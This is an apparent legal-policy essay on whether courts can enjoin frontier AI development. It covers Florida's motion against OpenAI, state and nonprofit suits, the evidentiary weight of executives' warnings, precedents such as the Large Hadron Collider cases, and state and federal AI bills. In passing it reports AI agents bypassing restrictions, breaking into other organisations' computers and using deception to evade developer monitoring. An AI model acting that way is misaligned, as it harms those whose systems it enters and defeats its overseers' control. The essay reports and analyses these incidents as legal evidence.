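A court has to make separate findings on harm and causation. Everyone in *Reserve Mining* knew that asbestos could kill people, but they disputed whether these fibres would do so in these amounts. Likewise, a plaintiff in an AI case can prove that eating disorders are deadly without proving that the chatbot made anyone's worse. Although the government argued at length about Microsoft's software, the 1997 injunction setting terms for its browser was overturned partly because nobody had offered evidence of irreparable harm.

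The feasibility finding is the easiest to get wrong, because the company knows most about how hard the order would be to carry out and has a reason to exaggerate. A judge who rejects an engineer's estimate of six months should identify the evidence for a shorter period, such as how long the company's last update took. An appeals court can then accept the finding as plausible, even if its judges would have believed the engineer.

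A page of findings may be enough for a three-week account lock, but the fuller list is necessary when a judge orders a model withdrawn or changed for millions of people. A plaintiff can't assemble that list in a weekend, so if the danger is too urgent to wait, the judge can start with a narrower order.

Even a complete record wouldn't have saved Amazon's injunction, because the appeal judges disagreed with Chesney about what the law prohibited. Such disagreements will be common while there are so few precedents on AI. A trial judge can reduce the risk to an order by basing it on more than one legal claim, where the plaintiff has them, and saying whether each would justify it alone. Amazon had argued only the two hacking laws, which the Ninth Circuit treated alike, so both claims failed.

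## Requests to stop the development of frontier models

Florida, a group of eight states, and a group of four nonprofits have separate suits pending against companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Some of the orders they seek would stop or limit the development of new frontier models. These requests are much broader than Amazon's injunction against Perplexity, which covered one use of one browser and still failed on appeal, and they have even fewer precedents to support them.

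### Florida's motion against OpenAI

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Highlands County on June 1, 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes ten counts, with claims of deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while it gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and offered instructions to children considering suicide. A federal judge returned the case to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026).

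On September 28, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, Florida's term for a preliminary injunction. Early reports called this an emergency request, but Walker and Lotz (2026) later corrected that in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*. Stan lists the orders Uthmeier wants.

| What Florida wants OpenAI to do | What a judge would have to settle |
|---|---|
| Develop no new models without independent safety guardrails | Whether development endangers Floridians, and who approves the guardrails |
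| Keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT | How OpenAI should check age and location |
| Collect no data from under-13s without parental consent and other safeguards | What OpenAI collects now, and how it would obtain consent |
| Stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy | Which statements are false |
| Make ChatGPT less human-like, including its use of the first person | Which wording to forbid, and whether the change would prevent harm |
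| Stop it prolonging conversations to keep users engaged | How to tell a useful question from a hook |

Five of these requests concern a product that people in Florida already use, and the state could support them with the kind of evidence New Mexico had against Meta. The request about new models is much harder to support, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet.

To support that request, Florida relies heavily on incidents in which AI agents bypassed restrictions or got into other organisations' computers. The motion cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour. Walker and Lotz add that the incidents vary in severity and that most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm. The incidents are good evidence that OpenAI doesn't fully control its agents,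 but weaker evidence that training another model would injure someone in Florida before a trial.

Florida's own rhetoric has the same weakness. *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), a Slashdot repost of an Ars Technica article, quotes the state's motion as crediting "the grace of the Almighty" for the fact that no OpenAI agent has yet compromised a water supply or shut down a power grid. OpenAI's lawyers will point out that the motion concedes neither has happened.

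OpenAI's public reply did not address the incidents. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Axios that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves", and that the company would work with states on policies for the whole industry and "not just one company". The second point has legal weight, because if competitors carried on, an order against OpenAI alone might leave Floridians in nearly as much danger. Judge Biedscheid refused to order Meta to end autoplay on its apps, partly because imposing this on one company would be unfair. The Florida court does not appear to have ruled on the motion.

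### Whether a voluntary pause weakens the case

Shortly before Florida filed, OpenAI announced it was pausing training on its most capable models. It said it would resume only with additional safeguards and "alignment improvements", meaning changes that make models behave more as their developers intend. Walker and Lotz report this announcement separately from Pusateri's reply, so OpenAI may not yet have offered the pause as an answer to the motion, though it probably will.

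In *United States v. W.T. Grant Co.* (1953), the Supreme Court held that a defendant can't end a case just by stopping the conduct at issue, since the defendant would be free to start again. But the plaintiff still has to show a real danger that the conduct will recur. Florida can easily prove that training will restart, because OpenAI has said it intends to resume it. It would be harder to prove that training with the new safeguards would be unlawful.

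The pause weakens Florida's request most by reducing the urgency, since a company that isn't training its most capable models can't cause harm before trial by training them. It also gives Florida an argument, because OpenAI can hardly claim that stopping for a while would ruin it, although a company would still much prefer not to need a judge's permission to start again. Florida might also present the pause as an admission that the earlier safeguards were inadequate. Under American evidence rules, a plaintiff generally can't use a later safety measure to prove fault, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make improvements, but can use it to show that the measure was feasible.

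In *Doe v. OpenAI*, Judge Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep an account locked after the company had already suspended it. A judge could issue a similar order here, with much less risk than a ban on development. The order could require OpenAI to give Florida 30 days' notice before resuming and a confidential description of the new safeguards. If the safeguards looked inadequate, Florida could ask for a hearing about an actual plan.

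### The eight states and the four nonprofits

Nagle (2026) reports in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging It Misled the Public About ChatGPT’s Safety* that eight state attorneys general filed coordinated suits in October, alleging that OpenAI concealed ChatGPT's risks to public safety. Some of the states also want limits on self-improving models, which help build more capable versions of themselves.

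The suits are still pending. If a company misled customers about a danger, a judge can order it to correct its statements and pay penalties. Deception is a weaker basis for limiting the company's research, just as the Navy's failure to prepare an environmental impact statement would not have justified ending its sonar training. Coordinated suits could also require OpenAI to follow several definitions of self-improvement at once, unless the states agree on one.

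The nonprofits' suit is the broadest. On November 12, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX in a San Francisco court. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) says the suit aims to stop the development of advanced AI systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and allows injunctions but not damages.

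Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that the companies cannot reliably control their systems and that these systems are "already autonomously breaking the law". California's Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff enforce many other laws, including those against hacking. The companies will probably reply that hacking offences require knowledge or intent, and that nobody at the companies told an agent to break into anything.

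*Amazon v. Perplexity* could help the nonprofits, because the Ninth Circuit treated an agent's user, not its maker, as the one gaining access. In some of the incidents, a developer was running its own agent in a test, so it was also the user. The plaintiffs would still have to prove what the developer knew and explain why an order against unauthorised access by agents would not be enough. Such an order might require tests to run on computers with no internet connection, and it would deal with the proven breaches without stopping anyone from training a model.

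### Executives' warnings as evidence

Both Florida and the nonprofits rely on what AI companies and their leaders have said about catastrophe. Stan quotes Florida's argument that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. Florida's motion cites an OpenAI essay and a letter from 1,300 AI industry employees that both call for enforced slowdowns if these become necessary. The nonprofits collected the statements in the table, except Paul Christiano's, which comes from the motion.

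| Statement | What it helps to prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, 2015: AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world" | Altman knew of extreme risks before OpenAI had any products | Whether any OpenAI model poses them; the company did not exist until that December |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 2025: about a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly" | Amodei doesn't consider severe harm remote | Which harm, when, and how much of it would come from Anthropic |
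| Google DeepMind, 2025: AI matching human intelligence could plausibly arrive by 2030 and "permanently destroy humanity" | Google has studied the danger | Whether its present models, or the next one, could do this |
| Paul Christiano, on joining OpenAI's board in 2026: "a meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term | A director considers the danger urgent | What evidence Christiano had seen inside the company, having only just joined |
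| Anthropic's share-offering document, 2026: the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic incident | Anthropic accepts that the harm could be enormous | How likely it is |

A plaintiff can normally use a company's statements as evidence against it. They could be quite damaging in a deception claim if the company's advertisements promised safety while its leaders said, privately or publicly, that they expected disaster. Such statements also make it hard for a company to argue that nobody could have foreseen an accident.

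One defendant's statement isn't an admission by the others. Musk's remark that developing AI was like "summoning the demon" can't establish what Google believed. Share-offering documents list remote risks because investors may sue over omissions. Executives may also exaggerate, since warning that a product could end the world implies that it is very powerful. Some warnings seem sincere to me, but their sincerity isn't evidence about a particular model.

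Specific evidence, such as METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report, would be more useful to a judge than Amodei's 25 per cent estimate, even though the review has gaps.

Someone who calls for regulation has not consented to an injunction, because they can want a law that slows every developer and still object to an order that stops one of them. If judges treated warnings as grounds for a shutdown, companies would also have a reason to stop publishing them, and the public would lose some of its best information about the risks. This is a reason for judges to be careful about what the warnings prove, but not to ignore them.

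### Standing and a state court's reach

A plaintiff needs standing, a sufficient personal stake or legal right to bring the case. Florida has little difficulty because its consumer protection law authorises the attorney general to ask for injunctions. Standing is harder for the nonprofits to establish because, since 2004, California's Unfair Competition Law has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property as a result of the practice they challenge. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court held that an organisation can meet this requirement if it diverts staff time and other resources to counter a threat to its mission. The nonprofits would need to prove such spending, separate from the cost of the lawsuit, and connect it to each of the five companies.

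California's courts are otherwise a convenient place to sue, since most of the defendants are headquartered there. Florida has to explain why its court should control research done elsewhere. OpenAI offers ChatGPT in Florida, so a judge there can hear claims about its effects on Floridians. Once a court has authority over a company, it can also order the company to act outside the state. It is harder to say whether Florida's law can govern what engineers do in California or at a data centre in Texas.

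In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the in-state sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. By analogy, Florida might ban the in-state sale of models trained without certain safeguards. OpenAI could then keep training those models as long as it didn't offer them in Florida. Florida wants an order against the training itself, which goes well beyond the pork law.

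Florida's best answer is that an agent trained in Texas could attack a Florida water system. In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper Co.* (1907), the Supreme Court agreed that Georgia was entitled to an injunction against smelters across the border whose fumes were killing its forests. But Georgia could show that the damage had already begun, and it sued in the Supreme Court, which hears such disputes between a state and parties from outside it. Florida is asking one county's court to set the pace of research nationwide because of damage that hasn't occurred.

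Companies may also argue that elected officials should decide these questions. A Hawaii lawyer sued OpenAI over an "imminent and potentially irreversible" risk to the state's residents. OpenAI invoked the political question doctrine, under which courts leave some disputes to the other branches of government, according to MLex's *OpenAI defends motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). The plaintiff replied that the US Senate had left states free to regulate AI when it dropped a proposed ten-year ban on state rules. In California, judges can decline an unfair competition claim that would require them to make complex economic policy. That discretion is probably a greater threat to the nonprofits than the political question doctrine, because a judge can use it without deciding anything about AI.

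### Public nuisance before anyone is hurt

Florida calls OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man", as quoted by Slashdot. A nuisance claim suits the state because it lets a court stop a continuing danger to the public as well as compensate people for past injuries. Courts disagree about how far nuisance law covers products. Biedscheid found that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, but Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021 because the state's nuisance law did not cover making and selling lawful products.

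Florida's other difficulty is that the disaster has not happened yet. *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981) helps plaintiffs here. A company was burying toxic chemicals above an abandoned coal mine in Illinois. The village feared that the ground would sink and release them, and its experts warned of explosions. Nobody had been hurt, and the company's experts thought the site was safe. The trial judge nevertheless ordered the company to close the site and dig up the waste, and the Illinois Supreme Court upheld the order because a substantial injury was highly probable.

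Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but thought the "highly probable" standard was too strict. He believed that the more severe the possible harm, the less likely it should have to be to justify an injunction. The plaintiffs in the AI cases need this principle. But the judges in *Wilsonville* knew which chemicals were in the ground and how they might escape. Florida would have to explain in comparably concrete terms how a new model could get out of control and what it could then do.

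### Terms a judge could use, and who would certify safety

"Superintelligence" usually means AI that greatly exceeds people at almost every intellectual task. There is no agreed test for when a model has reached that point, so engineers ordered not to develop superintelligence would not know when to stop.

The term "self-improving" is hardly clearer. Developers already use their models to write code and speed up research, as METR's assessment of Anthropic described, so a ban that was read broadly would stop an engineer from asking a chatbot to fix a bug in a training program. If the ban covered only a model that designs and trains its successor with no human involved, a company could comply by adding a token human step, such as pressing a button.

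A limit on computation is easier to write. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations, including those used in later rounds of training. A judge could bar a company from using more computation than in its largest previous training run, and an expert could check compliance against data-centre records. But computation is only a rough guide to danger. If engineers find a method that needs half as many operations, they can obey the limit and still get the results of a run twice the size.

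Florida's phrase "third-party approved safety guardrails" doesn't specify who the third party is or what it must approve. Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have no legal power to license models. It also isn't clear whether a certifier should give approval after a mixed finding like METR's, which was that the risk had been low but the company's report was not enough to confidently rule out misalignment. If the judge doesn't set the standard, a private organisation would in effect decide whether OpenAI may continue.

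Certification is harder still because an evaluator can't test a model before its developer trains it. Advance approval would therefore rest on forecasts and the developer's security plans. A more practical order would require tests at intervals during training. For example, the developer might have to stop after each doubling of computation and let a court-appointed expert test the partly trained model for hacking ability. Training could resume if the model stayed below a stated score. The judge would still have to choose the score, but could hear evidence about one ability rather than safety in general.

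### The lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider

Courts have previously faced a claim that research could destroy the world. The Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, smashes particles together at very high energies. In March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop work on it until a further safety review. They feared that it would create a black hole or a strange form of matter that would consume the Earth. They sued the US Department of Energy, among others, for failing to prepare an environmental impact statement.

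In *Sancho v. Department of Energy* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed a suit over the Large Hadron Collider without deciding whether the collider was safe. The law requiring environmental impact statements covered only major federal actions, and the United States had paid $531 million towards the collider, less than a tenth of the cost, and did not control it. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit held in 2010 that Walter Wagner, one of the plaintiffs, lacked standing because a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury. It added that the destruction of the Earth would in no way be attributable to the US government's failure to write an impact statement.

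Germany's Federal Constitutional Court also rejected a complaint about the collider in 2010. It held that the complainant had to explain how the experiments could conceivably cause the feared damage, however great that damage would be, and that general distrust of established physics was not enough.

The AI plaintiffs are better placed than Sancho and Wagner. They are suing the companies that do the work, in states where those companies operate or have customers. Some of the companies' leaders share their fears, while the physicists who ran the collider insisted that it was safe. The physicists also had an unusually good argument, because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and other bodies at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them. AI developers can't point to any similar natural experiment.

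### *The Black Hole Case*

In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson thought the courts had avoided the interesting question, which was what a judge should do if a request to stop the collider got past the procedural obstacles. The judge couldn't check the physics, and almost everyone qualified to give evidence belonged to a profession that wanted the collider to run. Weighing harms against benefits would not help much, because the loss of the planet would outweigh everything else.

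Johnson proposes that judges examine the people and institutions behind the science. A judge who can't tell whether an equation is right may still be able to tell whether the experts who rely on it have been careful and independent. Johnson suggests four kinds of weakness to look for, which the last column of the table applies to AI.

| Possible weakness | The collider | A frontier model |
|---|---|---|
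| The theory may be wrong | The argument for safety depended on theories that kept changing | Nobody can reliably predict from theory what a larger model will do |
| The work may contain mistakes | Someone may have made an error in the calculations | The tests may have been too few, or on the wrong version |
| Experts may be too trusting or fail to look | Physicists may have accepted a comforting answer too readily | Anthropic overlooked an eleven-month gap in a classifier |
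| Experts may have an interest in the answer | Most members of the 2008 safety group worked at CERN, which runs the collider | Company staff own shares, and outside testers need the company's permission |

The history of the collider supports the approach. Physicists first thought that no collider could make a black hole, but around 2001 new theories suggested that this one might make them often. CERN then relied on Stephen Hawking's prediction that tiny black holes evaporate at once, which nobody had observed. In 2008 its physicists added that if such black holes were dangerous, those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed the dense stars that astronomers observe. Each new argument may have been better than the last, but a judge who accepted the first one in 2000 would have relied on a mistake.

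Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg put this concern into numbers in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). The chance of a disaster is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose experts put the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one in a thousand safety arguments like theirs has a serious flaw, and if theirs is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in 10 million, a hundred times the experts' figure. The judge should therefore spend less time on that figure and more on how often experts of this kind get such things wrong.

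A judge can use Johnson's questions to tell when to distrust a reassurance, but not to find the true probability. The questions also apply to plaintiffs, since an expert who has built a career on predicting catastrophe has an interest in the answer too. In an AI case, they would be most useful for deciding whether to have the company's safety evidence independently checked before the next training run.

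### Posner's formula when the harm is enormous

People can easily confuse two probabilities when they apply Posner's formula to a catastrophe. P is the plaintiff's chance of winning the lawsuit. The chance that refusing the order would lead to the catastrophe, which can be called *q*, is part of the plaintiff's harm. If L is the size of the loss, the judge should grant the order when

P × q × L > (1 − P) × Hd

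Suppose a six-month halt to training would cost a developer $20 billion that nobody would repay. The lack of repayment is realistic in Florida, where the judge can excuse the state from posting a bond. If the lives of 8 billion people are valued at $10 million each, roughly the figure American agencies use to assess safety rules, L is $80,000 trillion. The table shows how small *q* can be before the court should refuse the halt under the formula.

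| Plaintiff's chance of winning | Smallest chance of catastrophe that justifies the halt |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 4 million |
| 30% | 1 in 1.7 million |
| 10% | 1 in 440,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 40,000 |

Suppose one expert puts *q* at one in a thousand and another at one in a million. If the plaintiff has a 30 per cent chance of winning, a judge applying the formula would halt training on either figure. On the higher figure, even a plaintiff with almost no legal case would succeed. The merits of the lawsuit and the evidence about the model therefore barely affect the outcome.

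Posner accepted this kind of reasoning to a degree. In *Catastrophe* (2004), he put a deliberately low value of $600 trillion on human extinction and considered a one in 10 million annual chance that an American particle collider would cause it. He thought any decision about funding the collider should include the resulting expected cost of $60 million a year. But he was discussing public policy, and a rough estimate is easier to use in a budget than in a court order.

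Developers can object that the formula favors whoever describes the largest disaster. By the same arithmetic, a judge would have stopped the Large Hadron Collider over a feared one in a million chance of catastrophe. They can also argue that *q* should count only the danger the order would remove. Say a halt would cut the chance of catastrophe from OpenAI by three in a million but raise the chance from less careful rivals by two in a million, for a net reduction of one in a million. If the second estimate were four in a million, the order would make catastrophe more likely. AI might also help prevent other catastrophes, such as a pandemic, so there would be enormous harms on both sides. The result would then depend on the difference between tiny probabilities that nobody can measure.

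Plaintiffs accused of inflating a tiny risk can fairly reply that some AI leaders' estimates are not tiny. If a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over ten years is divided evenly among five developers and twenty half-year periods, each developer's share for six months is one in a thousand, still far above the level at which the formula favours a halt. Plaintiffs can also argue that people evacuate the valley below a dam before the dam is more likely than not to burst.

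But the calculation depends on the 10 per cent figure, which is an opinion. Dividing it evenly also assumes that today's models are as dangerous as those of ten years from now, which hardly anyone believes. Under *Winter*, a federal judge must also find that irreparable harm is "likely", and a one in a thousand chance is not likely. That rule would prevent judges from shutting down research over far-fetched fears, but it would also make them refuse an order when there was a real one in a thousand chance of killing everybody. In *Reserve Mining*, which involved a smaller hazard, the full appeals court compromised by requiring the company to change its process within a reasonable time. That compromise works for AI only if someone can say which change would reduce the danger.

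### Holding up one experiment for a better review

In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), a court stopped an experiment without estimating the probability of disaster. University of California scientists had altered bacteria that normally help frost form on plants, and wanted to spray them on a potato field to see if the crop would survive colder nights. The experiment would have been among the first deliberate releases of a genetically engineered organism. The National Institutes of Health approved it, and a foundation run by the activist Jeremy Rifkin sued, arguing that the agency had not properly assessed the environmental risks.

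In 1984, Judge John Sirica issued a preliminary injunction against the potato experiment and against federal approval of any others like it. On appeal, Judge Skelly Wright upheld the injunction against the experiment because the agency had barely considered whether the bacteria might spread beyond the field. The experiment had to wait until the agency did so. The court lifted the ban on approving other experiments, since a fault in one review didn't justify stopping a whole field of research.

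The scientists sprayed their potatoes in April 1987, after further reviews and disputes, and no environmental harm followed. Critics of the order are right that it helped to delay a harmless experiment for about three years, and supporters are right that nobody had done the work to know it was harmless in 1984. A court should therefore consider the harm a delay would cause when deciding how long to allow for the review.

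A *Heckler* order would suit the AI cases better than a general halt. The judge could delay one training run until the company answered a specific question, such as whether its agents could reach the internet during tests. But Wright relied on a statute that required a federal agency to consider environmental effects before approving the experiment. OpenAI doesn't need federal approval to train a model, so Florida would need another legal basis for the duty.

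A court could base an order to pause development on the company's own promises. If a developer tells the public that it will run certain safety tests before developing a model further, and then doesn't, a state can argue that it deceived consumers. The judge could then order the company to run those tests before continuing. This would protect the public only as far as the company had promised to, and a developer that had promised nothing would not be subject to such an order.

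## Courts compared with regulators

A legislature can require more of a developer than the developer has promised and put a regulator in charge of the requirements, as the EU has done and three bills in the US Congress would do. Companies could still challenge the regulator's orders in court, but a judge reviewing an order would have a narrower job than one writing it.

### Reviewing an order instead of writing it

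Suppose a US agency blocks the release of an AI model because the model succeeded in 14 of 40 simulated attacks on a water company's network. The developer's experts object that the simulation left out defences that real water companies have. A judge reviewing the agency's decision would mainly have to decide whether the agency considered the objection and answered it sensibly. If a state had instead asked a court for an injunction on the same evidence, the judge would have to decide how dangerous the model was.

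| | Judge asked for an injunction | Judge reviewing an agency's order |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Is serious harm likely, and would this order prevent it? | Did the agency have the power to act, follow the procedure and give adequate reasons? |
| Evidence | Witnesses, declarations and tests from both sides | Normally the file the agency had when it decided |
| Scientific doubt | Usually hurts the plaintiff, who has to prove the danger | Usually hurts the company, which has to show that the agency was unreasonable |
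| If the case is weak | Refuse or narrow the order | Set the order aside or send it back for better reasons |

American judges defer most to regulators when the science is uncertain. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would have no significant effect on the environment, although nobody had built a permanent storage site. An appeals court found the assumption arbitrary, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor noted that the Commission had admitted the uncertainty and made pessimistic assumptions elsewhere in the same calculations. She wrote that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science".

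Her ruling didn't mean that the Commission was right. The United States still has no permanent storage site for spent fuel from its power plants, so nobody has tested the assumption.

An agency still has to explain its decisions. Less than three weeks after *Baltimore Gas*, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court set aside an agency's decision to drop a rule requiring automatic seat belts or airbags in new cars. The agency had concluded that the belts might not save many lives, but it hadn't considered requiring airbags alone. A judge can notice an omission like that without knowing engineering. A court could set aside a ban on an AI model for the same reason if the agency hadn't considered whether a filter would be enough.

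Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, even when a federal agency has offered a reasonable reading. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) overruled a forty-year-old doctrine under which courts accepted such readings if the statute was unclear. Congress can still give an agency discretion, for instance by telling it to set "appropriate" limits. The agency in the water company example would therefore get deference on whether 14 successes in 40 is dangerous, but not on whether a slightly retrained copy counts as a new "model" under the law.

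A judge who knows little about AI will probably do better at reviewing an agency's decision than at designing a remedy. But judges reviewing decisions mostly catch agencies that reason badly or exceed their powers. They may miss an agency that reasons plausibly from poor evidence, or one whose technical explanation hides a political motive. Governments can have their own quarrels with AI companies, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, where the appeals court deferred to the department.

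### Which problems suit a court

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave the classic account of what courts do badly in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, published in 1978 after his death. In one of his examples, a collector leaves her paintings to two museums "in equal shares" without dividing them up. Whether one museum should get the Renoir depends on who gets the Cézanne, and so on through the collection. Fuller called such problems polycentric and compared them to a spider's web, in which a pull on one strand changes the tension in all the others. Courts work by letting the people affected present evidence and arguments, but in a polycentric dispute most of those people take no part in the case.

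A filter on biology questions is a good AI example. If a judge orders a company to block more questions about viruses, fewer people may get help with a weapon, but vaccine researchers and nursing students will also lose answers. Some of them will move to a freely downloadable model with no filter. The company's lawyers won't necessarily represent any of them. Fuller predicted that a judge facing such a problem would get unexpected results, start consulting people informally, or redefine the problem until it was small enough for a court to handle.

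The best reply starts from Fuller's concession that nearly every lawsuit is polycentric to some degree. A court is often right to redefine the problem more narrowly. A judge can forbid a company to answer one narrow class of questions that both sides' experts consider dangerous without setting its whole biology policy. An agency also loses much of its advantage in an emergency. It can normally publish a draft rule and let affected users, such as researchers and nursing students, comment, but it will skip that step if it has to stop a model immediately.

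Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor, was more optimistic. In *The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation* (1976), he described judges who had spent years supervising the desegregation of schools and the reform of prisons. Their orders governed future conduct. The parties negotiated many of the terms, and the judges revised them as results came in. Chayes thought this could work well because a judge is fairly independent of political pressure, can fit the remedy to one institution, and has to respond to a complaint that a bureaucracy could ignore.

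In the New Mexico case against Meta, Judge Biedscheid refused to appoint a monitor because the monitor would have had to decide what to measure. The judges Chayes described would have treated that decision as part of their job. Biedscheid could have ordered each side to propose a way to measure harmful chatbot conversations, chosen one after a hearing, and revised it after six months of results. Offlimits brought the Dutch case against Grok because it thought regulators were too slow, which also supports Chayes.

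Donald Horowitz made the strongest objection in *The Courts and Social Policy* (1977). A judge sees only the dispute that somebody chose to bring, which may be unusual, and hears about the effects of the order only if a party comes back to complain. Judge Biedscheid would learn a lot about Meta's chatbots, but not whether teenagers had switched to another company's. A regulator that collects incident reports from every developer can compare companies.

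In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared the threat of damages with safety rules as ways to make people careful. Lawsuits have the advantage if the company understands the risk better than the regulator does, and they cost the public little when no accident happens. Rules have the advantage if the company couldn't pay for the damage, or if victims are unlikely to sue successfully.

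Suppose a start-up with $20 million in assets sells an AI agent that controls industrial pumps. Each year the agent has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a flood that does $1 billion in damage, and a safeguard costing $300,000 a year would prevent it.

Expected harm to everyone: 0.001 × $1 billion = $1 million a year

Expected cost to the start-up: 0.001 × $20 million = $20,000 a year

The safeguard is worth buying, but the start-up saves money by going without it because bankruptcy caps what it can lose. If the victims have only an even chance of tracing the flood to the agent, the start-up's expected cost falls to $10,000. A large developer could pay for the flood, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it more. But no company could pay for the catastrophes in the suits against frontier developers.

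An injunction avoids the bankruptcy problem because it comes before the harm. But someone outside the company has to foresee the danger, have the right to sue and be able to afford a lawsuit. The start-up's customers would probably not know that the safeguard was missing, but a regulator can demand that information from the company.

The practical reply to Shavell is that a regulator may lack the staff to use its powers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of a proposed framework for testing models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, would be responsible for the tests. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead. The requirement would therefore bind developers only as far as CAISI could keep up with them.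 Shavell recommended using rules and liability together, which seems sensible when neither the regulator nor the courts have complete information.

### What happened to California's shutdown clause

California came close to giving its courts explicit power to order an AI model deleted. Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill's language on court orders changed as it moved through the legislature.

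| Version | What a court could order | When |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, spring 2024 | Deletion of the model and its weights; as separate relief, a full shutdown | Deletion only after harm, or if there was an imminent threat to public safety |
| Assembly, early summer 2024 | Changes to the model, a full shutdown, or deletion of the model and of derivatives the developer controlled | If the model had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat |
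| Final bill, August 2024 | "Injunctive or declaratory relief", and anything else the court thought appropriate | After any violation of the bill |

The final wording is less alarming but not clearly narrower. The legislature removed the words "shutdown" and "deletion" together with the condition that limited them, but a general power to issue injunctions would probably have let a judge order either in a serious enough case. The judge would have had to apply the ordinary tests for an injunction, which might have protected developers better than the list did.

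The final bill would also have helped judges in two ways. Before training a model, developers would have had to be able to shut it down promptly and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths. Florida has no comparable rule to use in its case against OpenAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

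Its successor, SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, is about disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can ask a court for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law contains no power to halt or delete a model. It provides for injunctions to protect employees from retaliation for reporting dangers.

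New York also weakened its RAISE Act. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also let the attorney general seek an injunction, and it set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after the sponsors agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the release ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

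Under these state laws, a judge can more easily punish a company for hiding a danger or ignoring its own safety plan than for creating the danger. But the laws may improve the evidence in other lawsuits. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the incidents they cover include a model using deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring. A plaintiff who learned of a report of such an incident could ask the court to order the company to produce the records behind it.

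### The bills in Congress

Three federal bills would give the executive branch the power to block a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the draft SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

| Bill | Who would test the models | How the government could stop one |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and issue emergency halts |
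| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No advanced model could come out without approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The regulator could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would deal with much of what makes Florida's request difficult. Its evaluators would test a model before the company used it, even internally, so the government would have its own evidence instead of relying on news reports of incidents. CAISI could also require developers to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. An agency could define that term in a regulation after hearing from engineers, and change the definition later, whereas a judge would have to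 define it during a lawsuit.

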